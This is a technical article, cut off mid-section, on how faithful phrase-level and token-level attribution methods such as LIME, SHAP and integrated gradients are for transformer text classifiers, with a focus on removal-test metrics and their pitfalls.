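# Faithfulness of phrase-level and token-level attributions for transformer text classifiers

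## Tokens, phrases and attribution scores

A text classifier assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. Many current classifiers are transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models, and nobody can tell why one labeled a given review negative just by looking at its millions of learned numbers. A common way to explain a single prediction is an attribution, which gives each unit of the input a score for how much it contributed. A unit may be a word, part of a word, a phrase or a whole sentence. The choice matters because "bad" and "not bad" can have scores of opposite sign. An attribution is faithful to the extent that its scores reflect what the prediction depended on. Most direct comparisons between small and large units used classifiers about the size of BERT, a transformer Google released in 2018 with roughly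 110 million parameters in its standard version, so their results may not hold for much larger models.

A token is the smallest unit that a transformer reads. Before text reaches the network, a separate program splits it into tokens. Common words usually stay whole, while rarer strings break into fragments. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, gives the example of a blood pressure reading, "68/40", which is split into several tokens. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, trained a BERT classifier with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers to judge film reviews. Finally, an output layer turns the result into one probability per class, and the probabilities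 add up to 1.

Attention mixes the tokens together in each layer. The new vector for token $i$ includes a weighted average over all the tokens in the text, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is a transformed copy of token $j$'s vector. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive, sum to 1 and depend on the tokens' vectors. By the second layer, the vector at the position of "bad" already contains information from "not". The word "bad" therefore has no fixed contribution of its own, and every method below is a convention for dividing a joint effect among the tokens.

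### How the main methods score a token

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class on the full text $x$. The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes or masks one token, runs the classifier again and scores the token by the drop in probability, $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) applied an early version to recurrent networks, an older design that reads words in sequence. It found that scores can be negative. Erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" made the praise easier for the network to detect. Leave-one-out needs only one run per token plus one for the full text, but it underrates redundant evidence. If two phrases in a patient's notes each suffice for the label "urgent", removing either one changes the probability little, so both get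 low scores. In Delaunay's illustration, the probability falls only from 0.989 to 0.943, although the log-odds fall from 4.5 to 2.8.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes many random subsets of words from a text $x$ and records the classifier's probability $f(z)$ for each shortened text $z$. It then fits a surrogate model, a simple model that approximates the classifier. The surrogate is a weighted sum $g(z)$ with one weight for each word present, and the fitted weights are the attribution scores. The fit minimises $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z) - g(z))^2$, where $\pi(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ makes texts closer to $x$ count for more. Surrogate fidelity is how closely $g$ matches $f$. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near $x$, there may be no faithful linear surrogate.

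Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP, from 2017, treats tokens as the players and the classifier's output as the payoff. The score of token $i$ in the full set of tokens $N$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr],$$

which is the change that token $i$ makes on joining the tokens already present, averaged over every order in which the tokens could arrive. The scores add up exactly to the gap between the output for the full text and the output for the empty one. The price is computation. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains, the exact calculation ranges over all $2^n$ subsets of $n$ features, which for a sentence of 20 tokens means more than a million texts. KernelSHAP therefore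 estimates the values by a weighted regression on a sample of subsets; Delaunay used at most 512.

Integrated gradients requires access to the inside of the network. It starts from a baseline $x'$, for text often a row of blank tokens, moves in small steps towards the real input, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each input number along the way:

$$\phi_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

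A token's score is the sum of the attributions to the numbers in its vector, so token scores also add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. However, scores with the correct total can still hide interactions between features. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, trained a small network to give a high output when exactly one of two features is on. Integrated gradients gave the same scores when both features were off as when both were on, even though two strong effects cancelled each other in the second case.

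A token can be scored by the average attention weight that other positions place on it, which requires little extra computation because the network already computes these weights. However, $\alpha_{ij}$ measures only how much of a vector enters the mixture, not how that vector then affects the output. Because attention weights are always positive, they cannot mark a token as evidence against the class. In the later layers, the vector at a token's position also no longer represents that token alone. Janizek and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers doubt whether attention weights are a reliable guide to a model's behaviour.

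### Three ways to score a phrase

A phrase here is a run of neighbouring tokens that an attribution treats as one unit. Most published highlights already group tokens this way, because they show whole words and longer words are split into several tokens. Delaunay compared these word fragments with whole words on 100 inputs to a classifier with 0.8 billion parameters. For every method tried, scores on removal tests differed by no more than 0.03 between the two. This is weak evidence about larger groups, because it comes from one small model in one preprint, and the fragments of a word presumably belong together more tightly than the words of a phrase do.

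A phrase of several tokens can be scored in three ways. The one that needs the least computation is to add or average the scores its tokens already have. The second is leave-one-out with a larger unit, which removes the whole phrase and measures the fall in probability. The third is to fit a surrogate model whose features are phrases, so that each sampled text contains a given phrase whole or not at all. Ribeiro and colleagues did the equivalent for images in the original LIME paper, using patches of similar pixels as features. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) refits LIME with sentences as its features, on the grounds that removing single tokens breaks the grammar of the text.

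These procedures can diverge widely on a phrase like "not bad". In an experiment by Janizek and colleagues, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, gave "this movie was not bad" a 98.2% probability of being positive. The first row of the table below rounds that figure, and the other rows use invented numbers to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Text the classifier receives | Probability of "positive" |
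|---|---|
| this movie was not bad | 0.98 |
| this movie was bad | 0.03 |
| this movie was not | 0.40 |
| this movie was | 0.60 |
| not bad | 0.95 |
| (empty text) | 0.30 |

Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of 0.98 − 0.03 = 0.95 and "bad" a score of 0.98 − 0.40 = 0.58. These sum to 1.53, but a probability can change by at most 1. Removing the whole phrase gives a score of 0.98 − 0.60 = 0.38. The sum of the word scores is too high because removing either word also removes the effect the two have together, so adding the scores counts that joint effect twice.

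Shapley values behave better here, at least in the simplest version, which keeps "this movie was" fixed and varies only whether "not" and "bad" are present. "Not" then gets 0.375 and "bad" gets 0.005, which add up to the 0.38 from removing the whole phrase. The totals may differ if the other words can also be removed. A reader who sees only the token scores would also conclude that "bad" hardly mattered, although on these numbers it is strong negative evidence by itself and strong positive evidence after "not".

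If we fit a surrogate with two features, "this movie was" and "not bad", to the four texts they can form, counting each text equally, the weight of "not bad" is the average of its effect with the rest of the sentence present (0.38) and absent (0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65), or about 0.52. LIME favours texts close to the original, which would move that figure towards 0.38. Chen and colleagues use a method related to whole removal. They keep only the phrase and subtract the probability of the strongest rival class, which gives 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on the table's numbers. The importance of a phrase therefore depends on how it is scored, and a comparison between phrases and tokens is always partly a comparison between scoring procedures.

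Classifiers differ in whether they treat "not bad" as a unit, so we cannot determine from grammar alone which phrases a given classifier treats this way. Janizek and colleagues gave the same sentence to a convolutional network, a simpler design that reads short windows of words, and it predicted negative with 97.6% confidence. "Not" and "bad" had a positive joint effect in DistilBERT, but the joint effects that stood out in the convolutional network were negative, between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". A transformer may also fail to combine the two words. In *Unraveling Feature Extraction Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2023), a single-layer transformer picked up the negation of positive adjectives but apparently missed the negation of negative ones, such as "not bad".

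### Faithful scores and convincing ones

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes plausibility, which is whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable to people, from faithfulness, which concerns the model. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing the highlighted words with words that human annotators marked. They mostly measure faithfulness with removal tests, which take out the highest-scored units and record how far the probability falls or whether the predicted label changes.

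Agreement with human annotators and effect on the model's prediction can rank attribution methods in opposite orders. Delaunay compared leave-one-out with KernelSHAP on pairs of sentences where the task is to judge whether one follows from the other, and where annotators had highlighted the words they thought decisive. On the yes-or-no version of the task, at least 58% of leave-one-out's top words were among the annotators' choices, compared with 53% for KernelSHAP. Yet removing leave-one-out's top words lowered the probability by 0.47 on average, less than the 0.56 from removing KernelSHAP's.

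Phrase-level attributions can look more plausible than token-level ones without being more faithful. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows a negative film review containing the words "very little positive". Its own method highlights all three words, while rival methods tend to highlight only "positive", which readers wouldn't expect to be a reason for a negative classification. But the classifier might really have treated "positive" as evidence of praise and classified the review as negative because of other words, in which case highlighting the whole phrase would be misleading.

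Experimental evidence also suggests that people misread scores for single words. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) showed crowd workers 150 sentences from Wikipedia in which darker or lighter colour marked each word's importance to a model that supposedly told fact from non-fact. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. This rating should depend only on the word's own colour, so the study tested whether a neighbouring word's colour also affected it, such as whether the colour of "New" changed the rating of "York".

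In the first experiment, with 64 participants, the colours were random. Jacovi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 9,489 ratings, controlling for the word's own colour, its length and differences between raters. They counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if they were grouped together in the sentence's grammatical structure and also occurred together unusually often in Wikipedia. When the left neighbour belonged to the same phrase, its colour affected the rating in the same direction, so a strongly coloured "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important. Neighbours outside the phrase had the reverse effect. A second experiment, with 36 participants and real SHAP values, again found that neighbours mattered, but the significant effect came from right-hand neighbours within a phrase. These raised or lowered the rated word's perceived importance depending on how strongly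 that word was coloured.

Some neighbour effect seems fairly well established, since it appeared in both experiments and under several definitions of a phrase. Its direction is much less certain. The effect is also small compared with the influence of the word's own colour, and two of the three significant neighbour terms in the first experiment only just passed the usual threshold (p = 0.038 and 0.049). Jacovi and colleagues call the study a proof of existence, limited to English text, coloured words and crowd workers. They question whether explanations should keep presenting scores word by word. A single score for "New York" would at least prevent one half of the name from distorting how people read the other. However, no participant saw phrase scores, so whether people would read them more accurately remains untested.

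This is a reason to use phrases to help readers, but it is not evidence that phrase scores are faithful. The colours in the first experiment were random, so there was nothing for them to be faithful to, yet neighbouring words still changed how people read the colours.

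## How removal tests score an attribution

A removal test checks an attribution by acting on it. If the highest-scored units really drove the prediction, taking them out should change the classifier's output more than taking out other units. The check is indirect because, as Zhou and Shah point out in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022), nobody has a record of the model's true reasoning to compare the scores with. The procedure has five steps:

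1. Rank the units of the text from the highest attribution score to the lowest.
2. Take out the top-ranked units with some removal operator: delete them, put a mask token in their place, or replace them with other text.
3. Run the same classifier, without retraining it, on what is left.
4. Record how far the probability of the original class fell and whether the predicted class changed.
5. Repeat with more units removed, average over these cut-offs, and then average over all the texts in a test set.

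Only the order of the scores affects the result. A method that scores two tokens 0.9 and 0.1 does exactly as well as one that scores them 0.51 and 0.49.

### Measuring the fall in probability

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, gave the definitions that most later work uses. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. Let $f(x)$ again be the probability of the predicted class on the full text $x$, and let $r$ be the set of highest-ranked tokens. Then

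$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is the loss when the top tokens are removed, so larger is better. Sufficiency is the loss when only the top tokens remain, so smaller is better. Either can be negative. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives an example of negative sufficiency, in which a classifier rated a film review as more clearly positive when given only the words "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the whole text.

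Both formulas need a cut-off for how many tokens count as highest-ranked. DeYoung and colleagues first used the average number of tokens that annotators had marked in each dataset. Any single cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, so they also averaged over five of them, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\bigl[f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k)\bigr].$$

Here $|B| = 5$, $r_k$ contains the tokens up to the $k$-th cut-off, and $r_0$ is empty. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve" and was first used in image classification. If we plot the probability against the amount removed, a good ranking makes the curve fall early and leaves a large area above it. Sufficiency is averaged in the same way. The film reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens, so the cut-offs run from about 8 tokens to 387. The shortest texts in ERASER are pairs of sentences that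 average 16 tokens, so the 1% cut-off is well under one token.

Later papers kept the names but changed the details. Zhou and Shah remove one token at a time until nothing is left, and include the untouched text in the average. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, leave it out. If the probability of a five-word text falls from 1 to 0 at the first removal and stays there, the first version gives 0.83 and the second gives 1. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) averages sufficiency over texts that keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of their tokens. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when they have the same name.

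Removing any words usually lowers a classifier's confidence in its prediction, so DeYoung and colleagues also tested random rankings. On film reviews, with a classifier built on BERT, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and attention weights 0.129, against 0.058 for random order. The two metrics can disagree. On the sentence pairs, attention did slightly better than random order on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487). DeYoung and colleagues describe how to measure faithfulness as an open question and do not claim that their metrics are the best available.

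### Counting label flips

The other family of measures uses only the predicted class, not the probabilities. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero in ranked order, starting from the top and rescaling the rest, until the predicted class changed. They recorded how much of the ranking they had to remove. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, instead removed tokens from the text itself, on several kinds of classifier including BERT.

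Write $g(x)$ for the predicted class and $x^{(l)}$ for the text without its $l$ top-ranked tokens. The flip rate is the share of texts for which $g(x^{(1)}) \neq g(x)$, that is, the share that change label when the single top token goes. The flip fraction of a text of $L$ tokens is

$$\frac{\min\{\,l : g(x^{(l)}) \neq g(x)\,\}}{L},$$

and smaller is better, since a good ranking reaches the decisive tokens early. Some texts never flip, because the classifier assigns even an empty input to the original class. Zhou and Shah give those texts a flip fraction of 1, while Serrano and Smith leave them out, which makes the average look better.

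Removing a single token or sentence rarely changes the predicted label. Serrano and Smith tested networks that assign a weight to each sentence, and compared zeroing the largest weight with zeroing a random one. On each of four datasets, at least 84% of texts kept their label in both cases. They suggest that the evidence is often spread over the document, so any one of several sentences would be enough for the right label. Chrysostomou and Aletras found that removing the token with the most attention changed between 5% and 8% of labels on average, depending on the type of attention, and their best ranking reached 14%. A flip rate therefore depends only on the small minority of texts whose labels change.

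Probability drops and label flips can rank attribution methods differently because a flip also depends on the classifier's initial confidence. With two classes, the label changes when its probability falls below 0.50, so a text that starts at 0.55 flips after a drop of just over 0.05, while one that starts at 0.99 can drop by 0.40 and keep its label. Suppose removals guided by one attribution method lower these two probabilities to 0.54 and 0.59, and removals guided by another lower them to 0.45 and 0.95. The first method has the larger average drop, 0.205 compared with 0.07, but it flips neither label, while the second flips one of the two. With more than two classes, there is no fixed threshold, since a class with a probability of 0.40 can still be the top prediction if the others share the remainder evenly.

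Zhou and Shah scored the same rankings using both kinds of measure. Their classifier, RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, judged the sentiment of film-review sentences averaging 19 words. The table lists their results from highest to lowest comprehensiveness.

| Ranking method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Flip rate (higher is better) | Flip fraction (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
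| Beam search | 0.740 | 25.0% | 25.2% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 25.5% | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 23.0% | 36.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 16.9% | 39.6% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 26.4% | 40.6% |
| Plain gradients | 0.327 | 10.5% | 54.5% |
| Random order | 0.218 | 3.4% | 72.3% |

Comprehensiveness and flip fraction rank the methods in the same order. The flip rate, which tests only one token, gives a different order, with leave-one-out first. Leave-one-out comes first almost by definition, because its top-ranked token is the one whose removal alone lowers the probability most. On this dataset, the disagreement seems to come from testing one token rather than the whole ranking, and hardly at all from counting flips instead of measuring drops in probability. That may not hold for a classifier whose confidence varies more from text to text.

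### Equal numbers of units or equal numbers of tokens

So far we have assumed that two attributions rank units of the same size. When the sizes differ, the result depends on what we hold equal. For example, the sentence "The plot is not bad but the acting is awful" has ten tokens if we count each word as one. The probabilities below are invented.

| Removed | Tokens removed | Probability of "negative" | Drop | Drop per token |
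|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.90 | – | – |
| "awful" | 1 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| "the acting is awful" | 4 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| the four top-ranked tokens | 4 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

If we remove one unit per attribution, the phrase-level attribution scores much higher, with a drop of 0.60 against 0.35, and only removing the phrase flips the label. But the phrase makes up 40% of the sentence and the token only 10%. If we divide by the number of tokens removed, the token-level attribution scores higher, at 0.35 against 0.15. If we remove four tokens for each, the phrase-level and token-level drops are close, at 0.60 and 0.55, and both removals flip the label.

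A fair comparison removes (or keeps) the same number of tokens from the same text for both attributions. Per-unit scores favour long units, while dividing by length tends to favour short ones. This is because the probability can fall by 0.90 at most, and removing "awful" already accounts for more than a third of that, so each further token has less left to remove.

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared single tokens with pairs of tokens and pairs of longer stretches of text. The top-ranked item contains one token in the first case, two in the second and usually more in the third, so they matched the token counts for each text. Their scores need careful interpretation because they compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency from label changes, and define sufficiency as the share of cases in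 which the kept tokens preserve the label, so higher is better.

The same bias can arise between two sets of token scores. Some tests use soft removal, in which each token survives with a probability equal to its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* points out that a method with generally higher scores then keeps more tokens, and may look more faithful for that reason alone. The paper corrects for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. It applied this correction to Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the need to keep equal amounts of text also applies to models larger than BERT-sized classifiers.

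A fixed limit on the number of tokens removed may not fit whole phrases. A limit of 10% on a 20-token text allows two tokens, which is too few for a four-token phrase. An experimenter could cut the phrase short, skip to a shorter one or exceed the limit, and each choice changes the result. It is simpler to base the cut-offs on phrase length, by removing the whole top-ranked phrase and comparing that with removing the same number of top-ranked tokens.

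### Why the best phrases cannot beat the best tokens

At an equal token budget, there is a limit to what phrases can achieve. Every set of phrases is also a set of tokens. Let $P$ range over the sets of $b$ tokens that consist of whole phrases, and $T$ over all sets of $b$ tokens. Then

$$\max_{P}\,\bigl[f(x) - f(x \setminus P)\bigr] \;\le\; \max_{T}\,\bigl[f(x) - f(x \setminus T)\bigr],$$

because every $P$ is among the $T$s. A ten-word sentence contains 210 different sets of four words, and only 7 of them are unbroken runs. In the worked example, the words "the", "acting", "is" and "awful" are themselves four tokens, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.60. The token ranking managed only 0.55 with its top four, so it cannot have picked the best four tokens.

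The argument also applies to whole rankings. Any ranking of phrases becomes a ranking of tokens if we list the tokens of the first phrase, then those of the second, and so on. Removing text in either order leaves the same input each time a phrase is complete, so at those cut-offs some token ranking scores at least as well as the phrase ranking. The same holds for sufficiency and flips. The argument requires only that the removal operator leave the same text either way. If it replaces a four-token phrase with one mask but four tokens removed separately with four masks, the classifier receives different inputs and the inequality may not hold.

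Phrases can therefore score better than tokens only when the token ranking is imperfect. Such a result would still be useful, since every practical ranking is imperfect. But it would be evidence about the method that scored the tokens and would not show that the classifier processes text in phrases.

Ideally, we would measure how imperfect the usual rankings are by comparing each one with the smallest set of tokens that flips the label. Serrano and Smith treat this set as their gold standard, but they could not compute it because the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the length of the text. Beam search is a partial substitute. It builds a ranking one token at a time, tries each remaining token in the next place, and keeps only the most promising partial rankings, 100 of them in the table above. Zhou and Shah used it to find rankings with the largest difference between comprehensiveness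 and sufficiency. It beat LIME by 0.06 on comprehensiveness and SHAP by 0.13, and it took slightly less time than LIME. It still reached 0.717 when it kept only one partial ranking at each step.

These gaps roughly indicate how much better phrase-level attributions could score on that classifier. The true maximum may be higher than 0.740, since beam search does not check every ranking and did not optimize for comprehensiveness alone. However, a phrase-level method would have to find the right tokens while selecting only unbroken runs of tokens.

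A ranking chosen for its test score may exploit quirks of the test. Zhou and Shah checked for this by training classifiers that had to rely on known words. They gave each review a random label and inserted a matching sentence, such as "A total waste of time." for a negative one, so that only the inserted words could predict the label. When both classes received such sentences, beam search placed 67% of the inserted words at the top of its ranking, compared with 72% for LIME and 70% for plain gradients. When only one class received them, beam search led with 92%, compared with 84% for LIME and 77% for gradients. Beam search therefore still found most of the inserted words. But plain gradients, which had by far the lowest comprehensiveness of the methods in the table, came close to the top or beat several rivals here. A small advantage on a removal test is thus weak evidence that a method has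 found the words the classifier relies on.

### What makes token rankings imperfect

One cause is that words interact. Redundant evidence, which leave-one-out underrates, is the easiest case to see, and Edin and colleagues built a toy model of it. Each of its four features is either present (1) or absent (0), and the output is

$$0.7\,(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3\,(x_3 \lor x_4),$$

where $\lor$ means "or". With all four present the output is 1, and removing any single feature changes nothing. Leave-one-out scores them all at zero, so its ranking is a matter of luck. The best order removes $x_1$ and $x_2$ first and has an average drop of 0.6, while the worst has 0.325. A phrase-level version that removes $x_1$ and $x_2$ together measures a drop of 0.7, against 0.3 for the other pair, and gets the order right.

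Shapley values would also rank this model's features correctly, giving 0.35 to each of the first two and 0.15 to each of the others. But they can fail too. If the output is $0.2 + 0.5\,(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$, the Shapley values are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30. The top two features are then $x_3$ and one of the redundant pair, and removing them lowers the output by only 0.3, whereas removing the redundant pair lowers it by 0.5. No single ranking is best for removing both one feature and two, because $x_3$ is the best single feature to remove but is not in the best pair.

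Phrases do not help with every interaction. Edin and colleagues have a second toy model, with "and" in place of "or", in which each pair counts only if both its features are present. Removing one feature from each pair lowers the output from 1 to 0. Removing the first pair as a phrase deletes the same number of features but lowers the output by only 0.7, because removing the second feature in a pair has no further effect. On the invented figures for "this movie was not bad", deleting "not" alone even lowers the output more than deleting the whole phrase "not bad". A linguistically sensible unit can thus score worse on a removal test than a part of it. A phrase can catch redundant evidence that sits close together, but no phrase covers a complaint that appears at the start of a review and again at the end.

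It is less clear how often real classifiers behave like these toy ones. Edin and colleagues also used beam search to find the best and worst token orders for twelve classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For most datasets, keeping five partial rankings at each step was enough for stable results, but for news topics they needed 1,000. They speculate that the prediction for a news text changes only when several words are removed together, but they say nobody has confirmed this.

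The other cause of imperfect rankings is noise. Because LIME and KernelSHAP rely on sampling, tokens with similar importance can easily swap places. Zhou and Shah added random noise to the ranks that each method produced, and scores on removal tests fell as the noise grew. Larger units reduce this problem because there are fewer quantities to estimate. If we group a 20-token sentence into five phrases, there are only 32 subsets, so we can run the classifier on all of them and calculate exact Shapley values. A drawback of larger units is that phrases include words like "the" and "is", which use up the removal budget without affecting the prediction. Whether the gain in accuracy outweighs this waste probably depends on the classifier, the number of samples and the phrase boundaries.

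### What a score means by itself

An attribution with an AOPC of 0.25 could be close to the best possible or poor, depending on the classifier. Edin and colleagues tried every order of removal on restaurant and shop reviews of at most 12 words. The highest achievable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on reviews of the same kind as the test texts.

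Classifiers have different limits partly because some spread their decision over more words than others. Edin and colleagues compare two simple weighted sums of four features, one with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 and the other with 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. In both cases the weights are the true contributions, so an attribution that reports them is perfectly faithful. It nevertheless has a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on the first sum and 0.90 on the second. Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score between the limits for that classifier and text:

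$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}.$$

Rescaling often changed which classifier seemed to have the more faithful attributions, and Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had compared classifiers without rescaling. They suspect that flip measures have the same weakness, because a classifier that relies on few words changes its prediction sooner. Rescaling hardly changed the order of attribution methods on any one classifier. A comparison of phrases with tokens is therefore much more reliable if both use the same classifier and the same texts. Rescaled scores would also show how far each falls short of the best token ranking.

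Sufficiency is also hard to interpret, a problem Kamp and colleagues studied in 2025. They took words that people had marked as the reasons for a label in six datasets, including film reviews, hate speech and arguments. They then fine-tuned four models of 110 to 160 million parameters and measured the sufficiency of the marked words. A value near zero ought to mean that those words carry the information the classifier needs. If so, texts with low values should tend to be the ones the classifier labels correctly and the ones where the marked words help a model learn.

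The results did not support this. Across whole datasets, Kamp and colleagues found no significant relation between sufficiency and how much a model improved when they trained it to attend to the marked words. For individual texts, the relation tended to run the other way, with classifiers mostly more accurate on the tenth of texts with the highest sufficiency values than on the tenth with the lowest. The gap was as large as 62 percentage points for BERT on one task, but absent or slightly reversed for ModernBERT, a newer model of similar design. The formula may explain part of this pattern. Their illustration uses the probability of the correct label, and if the calculations did too, a text the classifier gets wrong starts with a low probability that has little room to fall.

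Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency can be used to compare attribution methods, but that it is unclear what a high or low value means on its own. They suggest the name "contextual impact", because the score depends as much on the effect of the removed words as on the words that are kept. A value near zero can mean that the removed words were irrelevant or that their effects cancelled out. Average sufficiency was positive for BERT and mostly negative for ModernBERT on the same texts with the same marked words, so the value cannot be a property of the words alone.

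## Whether a text with words removed is a fair test

A removal test runs the classifier on texts that nobody would write. In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) tested a fragment of a film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", which a classifier rated positive with 99.1% confidence. They replaced its tokens with a placeholder for unknown words, starting with the highest-scored. Confidence fell to 71.7% once "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" were gone. It then rose as they removed "The" and "and", reaching 94.8% when only "words" was left. "The" and "and" carry almost no information about a film's quality, so it is hard to attribute the rise to a change in the evidence.

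The main objection to removal tests is that the probability may drop only because the classifier handles broken text badly, and not because the removed words mattered. Such a text is called an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the texts in the training data. The objection is relevant to unit size because removing a whole clause may leave a grammatical sentence, while removing the same number of scattered words tends to leave gaps throughout the text.

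### What a classifier cannot have learned

Critics usually say that removing words can lower a classifier's score for two reasons, the missing information and the strange input, and that the two are hard to separate. Hase, Xie and Bansal, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this criticism is too weak. For a single trained classifier, removing the words did cause the drop, since nothing else changed. The shortened text would have been normal only if the classifier had been trained on different data, and it would then have been a different classifier.

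Their own argument is that readers expect an attribution to reflect what the classifier learned from data about which words count as evidence. But on inputs unlike the training data, the output depends partly on the random initial weights and on settings the designer chose. Their example is a BERT classifier trained only on single words from a sentiment dictionary. If we explain its predictions by masking the word, every score is $f(\text{word}) - f(\text{mask})$, and no training example contained the mask. Suppose two training runs both give "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but the first gives the bare mask 0.20 and the second 0.80. The word then scores 0.75 in the first run and 0.15 in the second, although both networks learned the same thing about it.

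How strange the input becomes depends partly on the removal operator. Hase and colleagues compared five:

- put a mask token in place of each removed token;
- leave the token where it is, but block the rest of the network from attending to it;
- delete the token and close the gap;
- replace the token's vector with zeros;
- average the classifier's predictions over words that a language model suggests for the gap.

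They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers per dataset, on film-review sentences and on sentence pairs. Then they removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. Every operator removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy must come from the operators. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and blocked attention. It was up to 4.7 percentage points lower with deletion than with blocked attention, and up to 10.5 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. Averaging over suggested words was regularly more than 10 points below the best operator.

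Hase and colleagues infer from lower accuracy that an input is further from normal text. This inference fits the last operator poorly, because suggested words should give the most natural text of the five. A suggested word can also be evidence for another class, which would lower accuracy without making the text less natural.

They propose training the classifier on texts with gaps so that such texts are no longer unusual inputs. For every training text, they added a copy with most of its tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. In a test with BERT on the sentence pairs, accuracy on texts with gaps rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between operators almost disappeared.

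However, attribution methods often scored worse on removal tests when the classifiers had been trained on texts with gaps, and the order of the methods sometimes changed. On the sentence pairs, LIME had a sufficiency of 0.20 for ordinary BERT classifiers, where lower is better, and Anchors, a method that looks for a few words that almost guarantee the prediction, had 0.12. For the classifiers trained on gaps, LIME did better than Anchors, with 0.27 against 0.31.

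The same study searched directly for the best tokens to keep or remove. Its most successful method starts from ten random sets of tokens, makes small changes and keeps only those that improve the score. With a budget of about 1,000 runs of the network per explanation, it beat LIME by up to 0.21 on comprehensiveness. Even trying random sets and keeping the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Like the earlier beam-search results, this suggests that token rankings for BERT-sized classifiers could be much better, but some of the apparent room for improvement may be an artefact. On the sentence pairs, the best sets had a sufficiency of −0.02 for ordinary classifiers, which were slightly more confident about the chosen fragments than about the full text, and 0.14 for classifiers trained on texts with gaps. Hase and colleagues suggest that fragments that push confidence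 to 0 or 1 are easier to find when the classifier has not been trained on fragments.

This does not show how much of an ordinary classifier's score is an artefact of removing words, because training on texts with gaps produces a different classifier, which may also weigh the words differently. The training copies also had random tokens removed rather than whole phrases, so the classifier was trained on far more scattered gaps than long ones. A fair comparison of unit sizes would need both kinds in training.

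### Beating random removals

Another remedy is to break the text in the same way at random and check whether the attribution does better. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, remove the rest and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{f(r) - f(\varnothing)}{f(x) - f(\varnothing)},$$

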